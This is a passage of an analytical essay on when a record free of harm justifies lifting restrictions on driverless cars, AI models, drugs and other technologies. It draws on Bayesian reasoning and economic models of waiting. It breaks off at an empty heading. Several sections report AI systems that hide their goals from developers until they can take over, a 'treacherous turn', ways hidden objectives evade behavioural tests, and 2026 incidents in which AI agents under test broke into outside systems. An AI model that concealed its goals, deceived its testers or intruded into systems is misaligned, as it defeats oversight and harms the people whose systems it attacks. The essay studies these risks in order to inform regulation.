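In the last rows, the new version needs more testing when the old version has a better record. A car exactly 100 times safer than a human driver would cause about one death every nine billion miles. An old version that drives 100 billion miles without a death is probably safer than that, so pairs with an almost perfect old version and a bad new one become more plausible than pairs in which both are only very good. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. The effect is large only after billions of miles,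 so it matters much less in practice than the 78% ceiling, which applies to a record of any length.

Zhao and colleagues argue that it may be unwise for an assessor to discard what is known about the old version and require 69 million miles from the new one. They add that the 69 million figure depended on strong independent reasons to think the old version was safe. The new version has only its resemblance to the old one. If engineers can give the same independent reasons for the new version, such as a simple backup system that stops the car, they can start from 90% again. They still have to check the backup against the new software, because a retrained system makes different mistakes, which the backup may miss.

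The assessor has to know what the company changed to decide whether to be 80% or 99% sure that the old version's record applies to the new one. Road tests of the old version can't settle that figure. Correcting a map is a much smaller change than introducing a new software architecture or thoroughly retraining a network.

### GPT-2 and its successors

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, it had to judge how far evidence about one version applied to a larger one. In February 2019 it published a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. In August, OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to release the full version.

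The strongest evidence connecting the versions came from Cornell University researchers, who asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to release the largest version. If the danger depends on how convincing the text is, and the largest version is hardly more convincing than one already in public use, then the smaller version's record applies to the larger. This is a good argument, but the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months, so its record was short.

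The other findings were less comforting. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist causes. OpenAI's program for detecting GPT-2's writing succeeded about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had suggested that a useful detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

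If machines wrote one article in 100, and a detector of machine-written text is right about 95% of the time for both kinds of article, then out of 10,000 articles it flags 95 by machines and 495 by people. About five out of six flags are therefore wrong. Investigators with such a tool could easily miss a small propaganda campaign, which makes the absence of known campaigns weaker evidence.

OpenAI acknowledged limits to its fourth finding, that there was no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had seen no actual instances. It said that it could not be aware of every threat and that determined people could build their own copies. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely if such programs grew more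 reliable and coherent.

That last caveat limits how far the record applies to more capable models. Propagandists may have left GPT-2 alone because they had no use for any text generator, or because it wrote badly. Only the first explanation would make later models safer too, and nine months without visible misuse fit both equally well. The record therefore supported releasing a slightly better version but not a much better one.

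In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations using its later models, and judged that none had gained much of an audience by using them. People who had expected propagandists to adopt better models were right, but the harm OpenAI could see was modest, and nobody could have learned either fact from GPT-2's record.

### Good behaviour while a system is weak

GPT-2 had no goals it could have hidden. Some writers fear that a more advanced system might behave well only because it is still too weak to gain from behaving badly. Its good behaviour would then add to the danger by making it look safe.

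The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), makes the case through a dialogue about a fund run by a fictional Bernie Bankman. Every investor who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of the original stake. The fund's spokesman says that anyone who trusts observation over theory must expect the next investors to do equally well. A character called the Epistemologist replies that nobody has observed the next investors' returns or the link between past and future returns, so the spokesman is relying on a theory as much as any critic.

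Bankman may be investing wisely and earning 20% a year, or he may be running a Ponzi scheme, paying early investors with later investors' money to attract still more. Investors would have been paid so far in either case, so *s*, the chance of a clean record if the fund is dangerous, is close to 100%. The payments therefore hardly change the probability of fraud. We have to estimate that probability from other knowledge, such as how hard it is to earn 20% every year and how often people who promise it turn out to be crooks.

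A scientist in the dialogue still feels that predicting more of the same involves less theory. The Epistemologist asks whether the fund would then keep paying until the end of the universe and beyond, and the scientist answers that it would not survive a nuclear war, for example. So even the scientist limits when the pattern will hold, and choosing those limits takes a theory. Simple extrapolation works for the mass of an electron, which physicists have measured for a century, because an electron has no known parts and nobody has other evidence that bears on the question. With a fund, the manager and the balance sheet provide other evidence about whether it will keep paying.

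Yudkowsky then applies the point to AI in five stages, which he admits are oversimplified. In the first, today's systems are too simple to consider harming humanity. In the second, systems talk openly about foolish plans to do so, and companies train them to stop. In the third, systems have more coherent goals, and training can still remove some of the bad ones. In the fourth, systems are clever enough to hide their goals and show their developers what the developers want to see. In the fifth, they calculate that they would win, and act. An observer who sees only behaviour would record an improvement after the second stage and nothing alarming until the last.

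Bostrom had made a similar argument ten years earlier. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a future in which driverless lorries and military drones cause occasional accidents, which become rarer as the software improves. People conclude from real data that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and calls this change a treacherous turn.

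A treacherous turn can happen even if the system deceived no one during testing. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose only goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Once it is capable enough, it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The early system has no secret plans for investigators to find. This is a capability-dependent harm, because the system keeps the same goal but gains new ways to pursue it. Better lie detection would help against a system that conceals its goals, but here investigators would have to work out what the system would do with options it does not yet have.

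### Objections to the treacherous turn

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make the most direct reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay about a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They object that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems cannot fail any test. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never planned for, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. If supporters of the theory say that a plotting system would look just as friendly, then friendly behaviour can never count in a system's favour.

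Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. The cookies would look the same if the coworker were just being generous, and nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison works because people have known many colleagues and hardly any poisoners. Yudkowsky's fund analogy supports the opposite conclusion because people have seen many offers of steady high returns, and a good number were frauds. Each analogy takes its prior from a familiar group. The disagreement is about which group a powerful AI would belong to, and neither the cookies nor the payments can settle it.

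Yudkowsky's dialogue uses the example of a coin found in the street to answer the charge that a theory is unfalsifiable. A single toss can refute the claim that the coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, yet the coin is more likely to be fair. A theory can therefore be true even if it is hard to refute. This does not excuse anyone from looking for tests, since a hundred tosses can test whether the coin is fair.

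Some readers thought that Yudkowsky had picked an easy target. One review published with his dialogue describes an unsuccessful search for anyone who really argued that AI will be safe because it has not killed everyone yet. Others pointed out that a competent empiricist would check how often such funds collapse as well as looking at Bankman's payments. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, since in the dialogue he attacks people who refuse to look beyond the payments. But the criticism matters for the wider debate, because refuting the spokesman does not answer the better arguments for optimism.

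One of those arguments is that developers learn from gradual use. Barnett and colleagues note that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, saw problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this stops working once an AI can defeat humanity, since nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp point at which this happens. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that AI systems will also go through a period when they can resist control in some circumstances but people can still correct them.

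A slow rise in ability gives people more chances to notice a problem, but this helps only if the problem appears while it is still small. Whether it does is the main point in dispute. A clumsy attempt to deceive would be a useful warning, but a system that could estimate its own chances well might wait until it was likely to succeed, and training that punishes clumsy attempts could leave only the systems that make none. Barnett and colleagues have good evidence that iteration fixes faults people can see, but much less evidence about faults people cannot see.

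In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations do not give important decisions to untested systems, so an AI has to prove itself in less critical work first. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

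This is a strong reply to the fear of an AI that takes orders too literally, because such an AI would also be foolish early on. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom's sponsor, whose AI passes every early test honestly. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and they can protect power stations, banks and networks to limit the damage from one bad system. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, and to be ready to change course. That would be sensible even if they are wrong about the danger.

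Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled out an impact. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that society can put such risks in a separate category and give them less priority. This objection seems right, since a 2% chance of an impact is worth preparing for while the measurements are still under way. The asteroid is also an unusually favourable example, because astronomers kept measuring the same object and knew the laws that governed its path. AI researchers measure one system and must then predict how the next will behave, without knowing any such laws.

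### What would count against each side

People who expect a treacherous turn have to say what evidence, available before it happened, would count against their view. Researchers could plant hidden goals in models of increasing ability and ask independent investigators to find them. If the investigators kept succeeding as the models improved, and the same methods found nothing in models without planted goals, the fear of undetectable goals would become less plausible. It would also become less plausible if capable systems repeatedly passed up chances to misbehave when they had good reason to think the chances were real and no one was watching.

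People who believe in gradual learning should be equally specific. Their view would lose support if a fault that developers had trained out of one version kept returning in more capable ones, or if models behaved noticeably better whenever they recognised a test. It would also be weaker if developers often learned of serious faults from damage in the outside world rather than from their own checks. In each case, someone has to name the models and the result in advance, because almost any mixed result can look like support afterwards.

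Some claims about deception sound impossible to disprove. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that when an advanced model appears to pass a test, the pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Taken literally, this repeats Earl Warren's mistake of treating the absence of sabotage as a sign of danger.

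Navaie's claim is right in a narrow sense. Suppose that, of 100 models, 80 are safe, 15 are dangerous and cannot hide it, and 5 are dangerous and hide it perfectly. A test catches all of the 15, and the other 85 pass. The chance that a model is a perfect deceiver rises from 5% before the test to 5.9% after a pass, but the chance that it is dangerous at all falls from 20% to 5.9%. A pass is still evidence of safety, although this test can never detect the dangerous models that remain.

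### The limits of behavioural tests

Most safety tests of AI models are behavioural, meaning that testers give the model tasks or questions and study what it does. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), such tests can reveal particular faults and, with good coverage, put bounds on how often a model misbehaves under the conditions tested. They do not directly measure what it would do under other conditions.

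Seth and Sankarapu make the stronger claim in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. They think the tests are enough to show that a model has a certain ability or to measure its bias.

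The conclusion is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but real models may sometimes reveal theirs. Suppose the prior probability that a model has a hidden objective is 20%, and that such a model has a 1% chance of revealing it in each of 300 independent tests. It would pass all of them only 5% of the time, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 1.2%. If a more capable model reveals its objective only once in 10,000 tests, it would pass all 300 about 97% of the time, and a clean result only lowers the probability to 19.5%. The same clean result on the same tests can therefore be much weaker evidence about a more capable version.

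Testers can respond by adding tests, making them harder to recognise, or looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu favour methods such as linear probes, which are simple statistical tests of the numbers inside a model as it works. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a blind contest to uncover hidden objectives, in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals did much better than a team without access to data. Some of that advantage may have come from the data rather than the tools.

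Probes may also fail to transfer to larger models. Researchers check them on known examples of deception, usually in smaller models, and then have to assume that deception looks similar inside a larger one. Seth and Sankarapu think that outside verifiers could already run probes securely on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that full tests of the largest models aren't yet possible. They concede that probes might only seem rigorous, so they want three different kinds of internal evidence to agree. Independent verifiers also generally lack the access to models' internals that this work requires.

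To their credit, Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or internal methods proved no better at telling safe models from cleverly dangerous ones. Their third condition, that oversight bodies come to accept documents about a company's procedures as sufficient proof, is a poor one because officials can accept weak evidence.

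### How quickly a record goes out of date

A harm-free record can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the record covers the model together with its tools, instructions and permissions. A company can change what its product can do without retraining the model, by connecting it to a web browser or letting it work for longer, and a regulator who tracks only the model's name would miss the change.

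New models are especially likely to make slow studies out of date before the studies end. If the length of task that AI agents can carry out alone keeps doubling about every seven months, the rate Bengio and colleagues reported, a three-year study of today's agents will end when agents can handle tasks about 35 times as long. The study may still be useful for harms that depend mainly on how people react to AI, such as dependence on a chatbot. It would provide almost no evidence that the newer agents cannot break into a computer network.

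From July 2026 on, OpenAI and other developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real outside systems. The first case to become public involved Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that in 2019 had decided against releasing a large version of GPT-2. Earlier attackers had used AI for single tasks such as writing phishing emails. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company said that an autonomous system had carried out this intrusion from start to finish. The system stole internal credentials, though Hugging Face saw no sign that it had tampered with public models.

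GPT-2's record was no evidence about this harm, because a program that only writes text cannot break into computer systems. The safe use of more recent products was not much better evidence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the main model involved in the intrusion was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, and that the models were running without the safeguards it gives its products. These differences are a fair reason not to judge the products by the intrusion, but they also mean that millions of safe conversations with the products were little evidence about the prototype.

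Both sides of the earlier argument can find support in these cases. The models did damage during tests that were supposed to come before any consequential use, which counts against the view that systems prove themselves safely in small steps. But people noticed the intrusions, investigated them and survived them. A world with such warnings is closer to the one Barnett and colleagues describe than to one in which the first visible failure is too severe to recover from. The intrusions are weak evidence about hidden long-term goals, since a system can break into a computer to complete the task it was given.

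A regulator can reduce the problem of outdated records by listing the abilities that the feared harm requires and testing every new version for them, using the tools it will have when deployed. For mass propaganda, the list might include writing coherently over many pages, and for network intrusion, finding unknown flaws and working for hours without help. A new version that still lacks a necessary ability cannot cause the harm, just as earlier versions could not. Once a version has all the necessary abilities, its safety record for that harm starts from zero, however long earlier versions ran without incident.

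## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of lifting too soon

Suppose a drug and a food colouring each have a 2% chance of killing anyone who takes them. Patients who will otherwise die within months should probably take the drug, but nobody should accept that risk to make food brighter. A safety record, even when corrected for latency, luck and new versions, shows only how likely harm is. The decision-maker also has to estimate what people lose while the restriction lasts, what they would lose if it were lifted too soon, and how much could be learned by waiting another year.

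### A rule for waiting one more year

Imagine a regulator who can lift a restriction now or study the technology for a year and then decide. Lifting now brings benefits of *b* in the coming year and *V* in all later years. With probability *p* the technology is dangerous, and lifting then also causes an irreversible loss, *L*. If there is a danger, the year of study has a probability *q* of revealing it, and the study never raises a false alarm. (In the notation of the earlier sections, *q* is 1 − *s* for that year.)

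On average, lifting now is worth:

*b* + *V* − *pL*

A regulator who waits gives up *b*. With probability *pq*, the study reveals a danger and the restriction stays, so nobody gains or loses anything more. Otherwise the regulator lifts the restriction a year late and gets *V*, but suffers *L* if there was a danger that the study missed. On average, waiting is worth:

(1 − *pq*)*V* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

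Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better if:

*pq*(*L* − *V*) > *b*

The left side is the chance that the year of study prevents a disaster, multiplied by the net saving if it does, and the right side is the cost of that year.

Suppose *b* = 1, *V* = 20, *L* = 1,000 and *p* = 1%. If the study has a 20% chance of revealing the danger if it exists, the left side is 1.96 and the regulator should wait. If the chance is 5%, the left side is 0.49 and the regulator should lift the restriction now. The break-even chance is about 10%. The probability of danger is 1% in each case, so people who agree on that probability can still disagree about waiting because they disagree about how likely the study is to reveal the danger.

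A year without bad news lowers *p*, which makes the next year of waiting less valuable. With *q* at 20% and the other figures unchanged, the calculation develops like this:

| Years of study without bad news | Probability of danger | Expected saving from one more year | Cost of one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80% | 1.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64% | 1.26 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.51% | 1.01 | 1 |
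| 4 | 0.41% | 0.81 | 1 |

The regulator should lift the restriction after four years. The technology will not have been proved safe by then, since a 0.41% chance of danger remains, but continuing to look for the danger would lose more in delayed benefits than it would be expected to save in prevented harm.

If people can discover the danger only by using the technology, *q* is zero and the regulator learns nothing about the danger by waiting. It then has to choose between lifting the restriction, keeping it indefinitely, and allowing enough limited use to learn from.

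The rule also assumes that the regulator would want to lift the restriction after a year without bad news. If *p* were 5%, lifting now would lose 29 on average, and a year of study without bad news would lower *p* only to about 4%, which is still too high to lift the restriction. The restriction should then stay, and one more year is unlikely to change that.

### The value of keeping options open

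Economists call the left side of the rule quasi-option value. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974). *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A planner can postpone building but cannot undo it. If better information about the land's value is coming, a planner who ignores that will build too readily. This is true even of a planner who doesn't mind taking risks.

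In the example above, waiting a year without studying the technology is worth 10, because the regulator lifts the restriction a year late and has learned nothing. Waiting with the better study is worth 11.96. The difference, 1.96, is the quasi-option value. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for this value to exist: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to learn.

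Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since a patient may die before a drug that could have helped goes on sale. Under the rule, such deaths count toward *b*, so *b* may be large.

American officials faced both kinds of irreversible loss in 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at an army base. Hansen and Tickner recount that one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have delayed the injections, which can't be undone, without delaying production. Other officials thought distribution would take too long if the flu came back. They had some reason to worry, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before a flu epidemic took hold.

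The government went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million people, but the flu did not return. When officials suspended the programme in mid-December, they had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

The prospect of learning more about a risk can either strengthen or weaken the case for caution now. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich consider a society whose consumption does lasting damage of unknown size, and which will learn more about the damage later. The prospect of learning gives the society a reason to limit the damage now, so that it can respond to what it discovers. But being able to adjust later also makes the future less worrying, which weakens the case for sacrifice today.

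For a standard class of preferences, Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of learning more about a risk justifies extra caution now only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much uncertainty about the future makes them save. If people's relative risk aversion is a constant, γ, the condition reduces to γ < 1. Economists often assume that γ is 1 or more, in which case the prospect of learning would not justify extra caution.

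This result matters most for harms that build up gradually and that people can offset by cutting back later. Arrow and Fisher identified a separate reason for caution when a step is irreversible.

### Learning by waiting or by use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. The economist Myrick Freeman pointed out that development may itself produce the information. Replying to him in *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) called Arrow and Fisher's assumption "independent learning". Economists now have the same disagreement about AI.

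*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back. People become more confident in the new technology as years pass without a disaster, and they learn at the same speed however many sectors have switched. In this model, the best course is therefore to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later.

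In their main example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology are stuck with damage worth one to five times their output. The probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities, and because the benefits lost in a short delay are small compared with the enormous benefits that come later.

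These delays are long partly because the example assumes that both technologies are equally productive at first. Switching therefore brings no gain in the first year and, with the smaller growth advantage, only about 6% after ten years. In the waiting rule, *b* starts at zero. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector should adopt the slower-growing version for about 18 years, but a 10% head start in productivity would reduce the wait to about ten. Anyone who uses the model to defend a long restriction on AI should first check how useful AI already is.

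*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn about harms by using AI. In its two-period model, wider use of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover any danger before the second, and full use is certain to reveal it.

Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 in each period if it is dangerous, and that both periods count equally. Someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI if the probability of danger were below 25%. The table shows how much AI people should adopt in the first period under Gans's assumptions. (The formulas printed in the 2024 draft contain algebraic slips, so these figures come directly from its assumptions.)

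| Probability of danger | If nobody can learn anything | If use reveals danger and people can stop | If use reveals danger but people cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 67% |
| 26% | None | Full | 47% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

If the chance that AI is unsafe is 35%, people expect to lose 0.4 in the first period. But they have a 65% chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second, so the experiment is worth 0.25. The prospect of learning can therefore make a mild pessimist bolder if they can stop, while it makes an optimist more cautious if they cannot.

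Each model seems right for some harms. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI system can break into a computer network before releasing it. Gans points out that laboratory tests are less informative when the harm depends on how people respond. A school might see at once that chatbots make homework harder to mark, but learn only after years of use how pupils and teachers adapt. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use may teach people about misuse, and leave this for future work.

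However, the case for learning by use is weak if the harm is slow to appear. Gans assumes that full use for one period reveals the danger. With BSE, years of early exposure revealed almost nothing, and nobody could undo that exposure.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a developer who is more optimistic than the public about a new system. A tax equal to the expected harm does not correct for this, because the regulator cannot see what the developer believes. They find that the regulator should either allow release at once or first require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to decide whether to permit wider release or withdraw the system. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a trial.

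In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it, and that the firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that a cap on the technology's scale, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives, gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows or wants. A firm that stays below the cap probably sees some value in waiting for bad news, and the public also benefits from that caution. The proof concerns the worst case, so another rule might do better on average.

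A delay can also be worthwhile because it gives researchers time to make the technology safer, even if nobody learns whether it was dangerous. If a year of work would remove a fraction *r* of the danger, waiting is better when *prL* exceeds *b*. With the earlier figures, the work would have to remove more than 10% of the danger.

The main unknown in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is how much safety research achieves in a year. Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the risk near 1% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. For the regulator to meet both limits, safety research would have to cut the danger from the most advanced model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings.

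If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator could not keep both promises. Nobody has measured its productivity, and the scenario's figures are judgements. Gan also points out that a pause does not remove the danger from models already in use.

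### Losses too large to count

The waiting rule works only if *L* is finite. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that some losses are infinite. They call such a loss ruin, by analogy with a gambler who loses everything and cannot play again. No benefit can make up for any chance of an infinite loss, so they conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply and that proponents must instead show with near-certainty that the technology is safe. They limit this demand to severe threats to public health or the environment as a whole, and they count genetically modified crops among those threats.

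Small risks of ruin are worth worrying about when people take them repeatedly. If people take a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying civilisation every year for 1,000 years, the chance of disaster is 63%. A regulator who approved each risk separately might never notice the combined risk.

The claim that the loss is infinite is more problematic. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 1999 that catastrophe arguments of this kind share a flaw with Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. The flaw is that someone can usually imagine an equally terrible result of the opposite choice. Modified crops might destabilise an ecosystem, but a ban might leave farmers without a crop that could survive a new plant disease. If both possible losses are infinite, comparing them can't show which choice is better. This is a stronger version of Sunstein's objection that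 restrictions create risks too.

If the loss were infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would be reason to forbid the technology, so near-certainty that the technology is safe would not be enough. By accepting near-certainty, Taleb and colleagues in effect treat the loss as enormous but finite.

Most of their conclusion still holds if the loss is enormous but finite. If *L* in the earlier example were a million instead of 1,000, and the study had a 20% chance of revealing a danger, the regulator should wait unless the probability of danger were below about one in 200,000. A record of safe use would rarely be long enough to show that the probability is that low, so the case for lifting the restriction would have to rest mainly on knowledge of how the technology works.

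Refusing to act can also be deadly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building a superintelligent AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. Building it would then increase life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

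These thresholds include only people who are already alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be justified if they reduce the risk of extinction and if future generations count. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose losses belong in *L*, and no safety record can settle that question.

Bostrom's results on timing resemble the waiting rule. The longest worthwhile delays come when safety research makes fairly slow but still useful progress. If the research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, a long delay achieves little.

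### What each mistake has cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much Americans had lost because of the 1962 law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that Peltzman concluded the law had not reduced the share of new drugs that were ineffective. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

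The fall in new drugs was large, but the law was probably not its only cause, since new drugs also became scarcer in Britain, where companies did not yet have to prove that their drugs worked. Peltzman judged how useful drugs were by their sales, which is a weak test if doctors and patients can't tell which drugs work, as the law's supporters believed. The FDA later removed hundreds of ineffective products, which suggests that the supporters were at least partly right.

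Later research measured the effects of delay more directly. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines in return. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn at about 56,000 years at most, even if faster review caused all of it.

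Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. A reform can save lives overall even if its deadlines cause some bad decisions. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait without reducing what the agency learns, so it is a better remedy than asking the same staff to hurry.

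In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan argues that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits to health and the economy. He also points out that people who can't get an approved treatment may use an unsafe or useless one that the FDA does not control. Estimates of a restriction's benefits are too high if they assume that these people take nothing.

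Regulators hear much more about drugs approved too soon than about drugs approved too late. A patient injured by a bad drug can name the drug and sue, but the family of someone who died a year before a good drug arrived may never learn that it existed. Monitoring for injuries therefore does not reveal the harm done by keeping a restriction, which someone has to estimate separately.

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four, which is the best-known evidence that regulators seldom restrict harmless things. They collected the cases from publications, websites and interviews, but most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, where there were none, against national reviews and journal articles. For an earlier volume, the editors had invited industry to submit examples,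 but no suitable ones emerged.

But only one of the four accepted cases, food irradiation, is a restriction that kept a useful technology off the market. The response to swine flu was a vaccination campaign, the response to corn blight was to plant more corn, and saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label. Irradiation kills bacteria in food, but the FDA gave it no new approvals for years after safety concerns arose in the late 1960s. The US Department of Agriculture later estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

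Hansen and Tickner's method also misses some costly restrictions. They do not count the long halt in American orders for nuclear power stations, partly because no law imposed it and partly because cost and waste were also reasons for it. Their list could not include a drug that a company never developed because testing was too expensive.

Even a complete count of false alarms would not show whether regulators are too cautious. In the example at the start of this section, the regulator was right to wait although the technology had only a 1% chance of being dangerous. If regulators made 100 such decisions, about 99 of the technologies would be harmless, and critics could list those restrictions as false alarms. A very low count could mean that regulators act only once they are almost sure of harm, which would be too late for a loss as large as the one in the example.

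## Lifting a restriction in stages

A regulator who cannot decide between keeping a restriction and lifting it can lift it for a limited number of users and see what happens before deciding about the rest. Some people get the benefit early if the technology is safe, and fewer are harmed than in a full release if it is dangerous. This works only if each stage can reveal the harm that matters for the next one, and if the regulator can still reimpose the restriction.

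### Writing the plan before the first stage

Suppose a city bans driverless taxis but is willing to try them. The regulator might first allow 100 cars on dry city streets for a year, or about five million miles if each car drives 50,000. Before the cars start, it announces what it will count and what result will allow the next stage. Waymo uses a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the areas it serves, so human drivers would have about 19 over five million miles. Cars no safer than human drivers would have 11 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so the regulator could allow the next stage if there are no more than 11.

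A second stage with 500 cars would cover 25 million miles in a year, enough to test for serious injuries. By the same benchmark, human drivers would have about five crashes over that distance that seriously injured or killed someone. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, there would be about a 3% chance of seeing one such crash or none. The fleet therefore grows only after the more common harms have proved acceptably rare, and the added miles make it possible to measure the rarer ones.

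The next stage should also stay within the conditions that the evidence covers. Aviation authorities extended the routes of twin-engine airliners step by step in much the same way. The cities in Waymo's record get no appreciable snow, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. In July 2026 Waymo said it would soon run cars without a human specialist in Denver, which does get snow, at first only for its own employees. A small new stage like this is sensible because about 159 million miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles are weak evidence about winter driving in Denver.

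Finally, the regulator specifies which events will bring the restriction back, and to what extent. A rise in near misses might freeze the fleet at its current size. A serious crash that the software caused might send the company back one stage until it finds the fault, and hiding data might end the permit. If the regulator decides this in advance, it doesn't have to argue about what counts as serious right after someone is hurt.

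### How far the next stage can go

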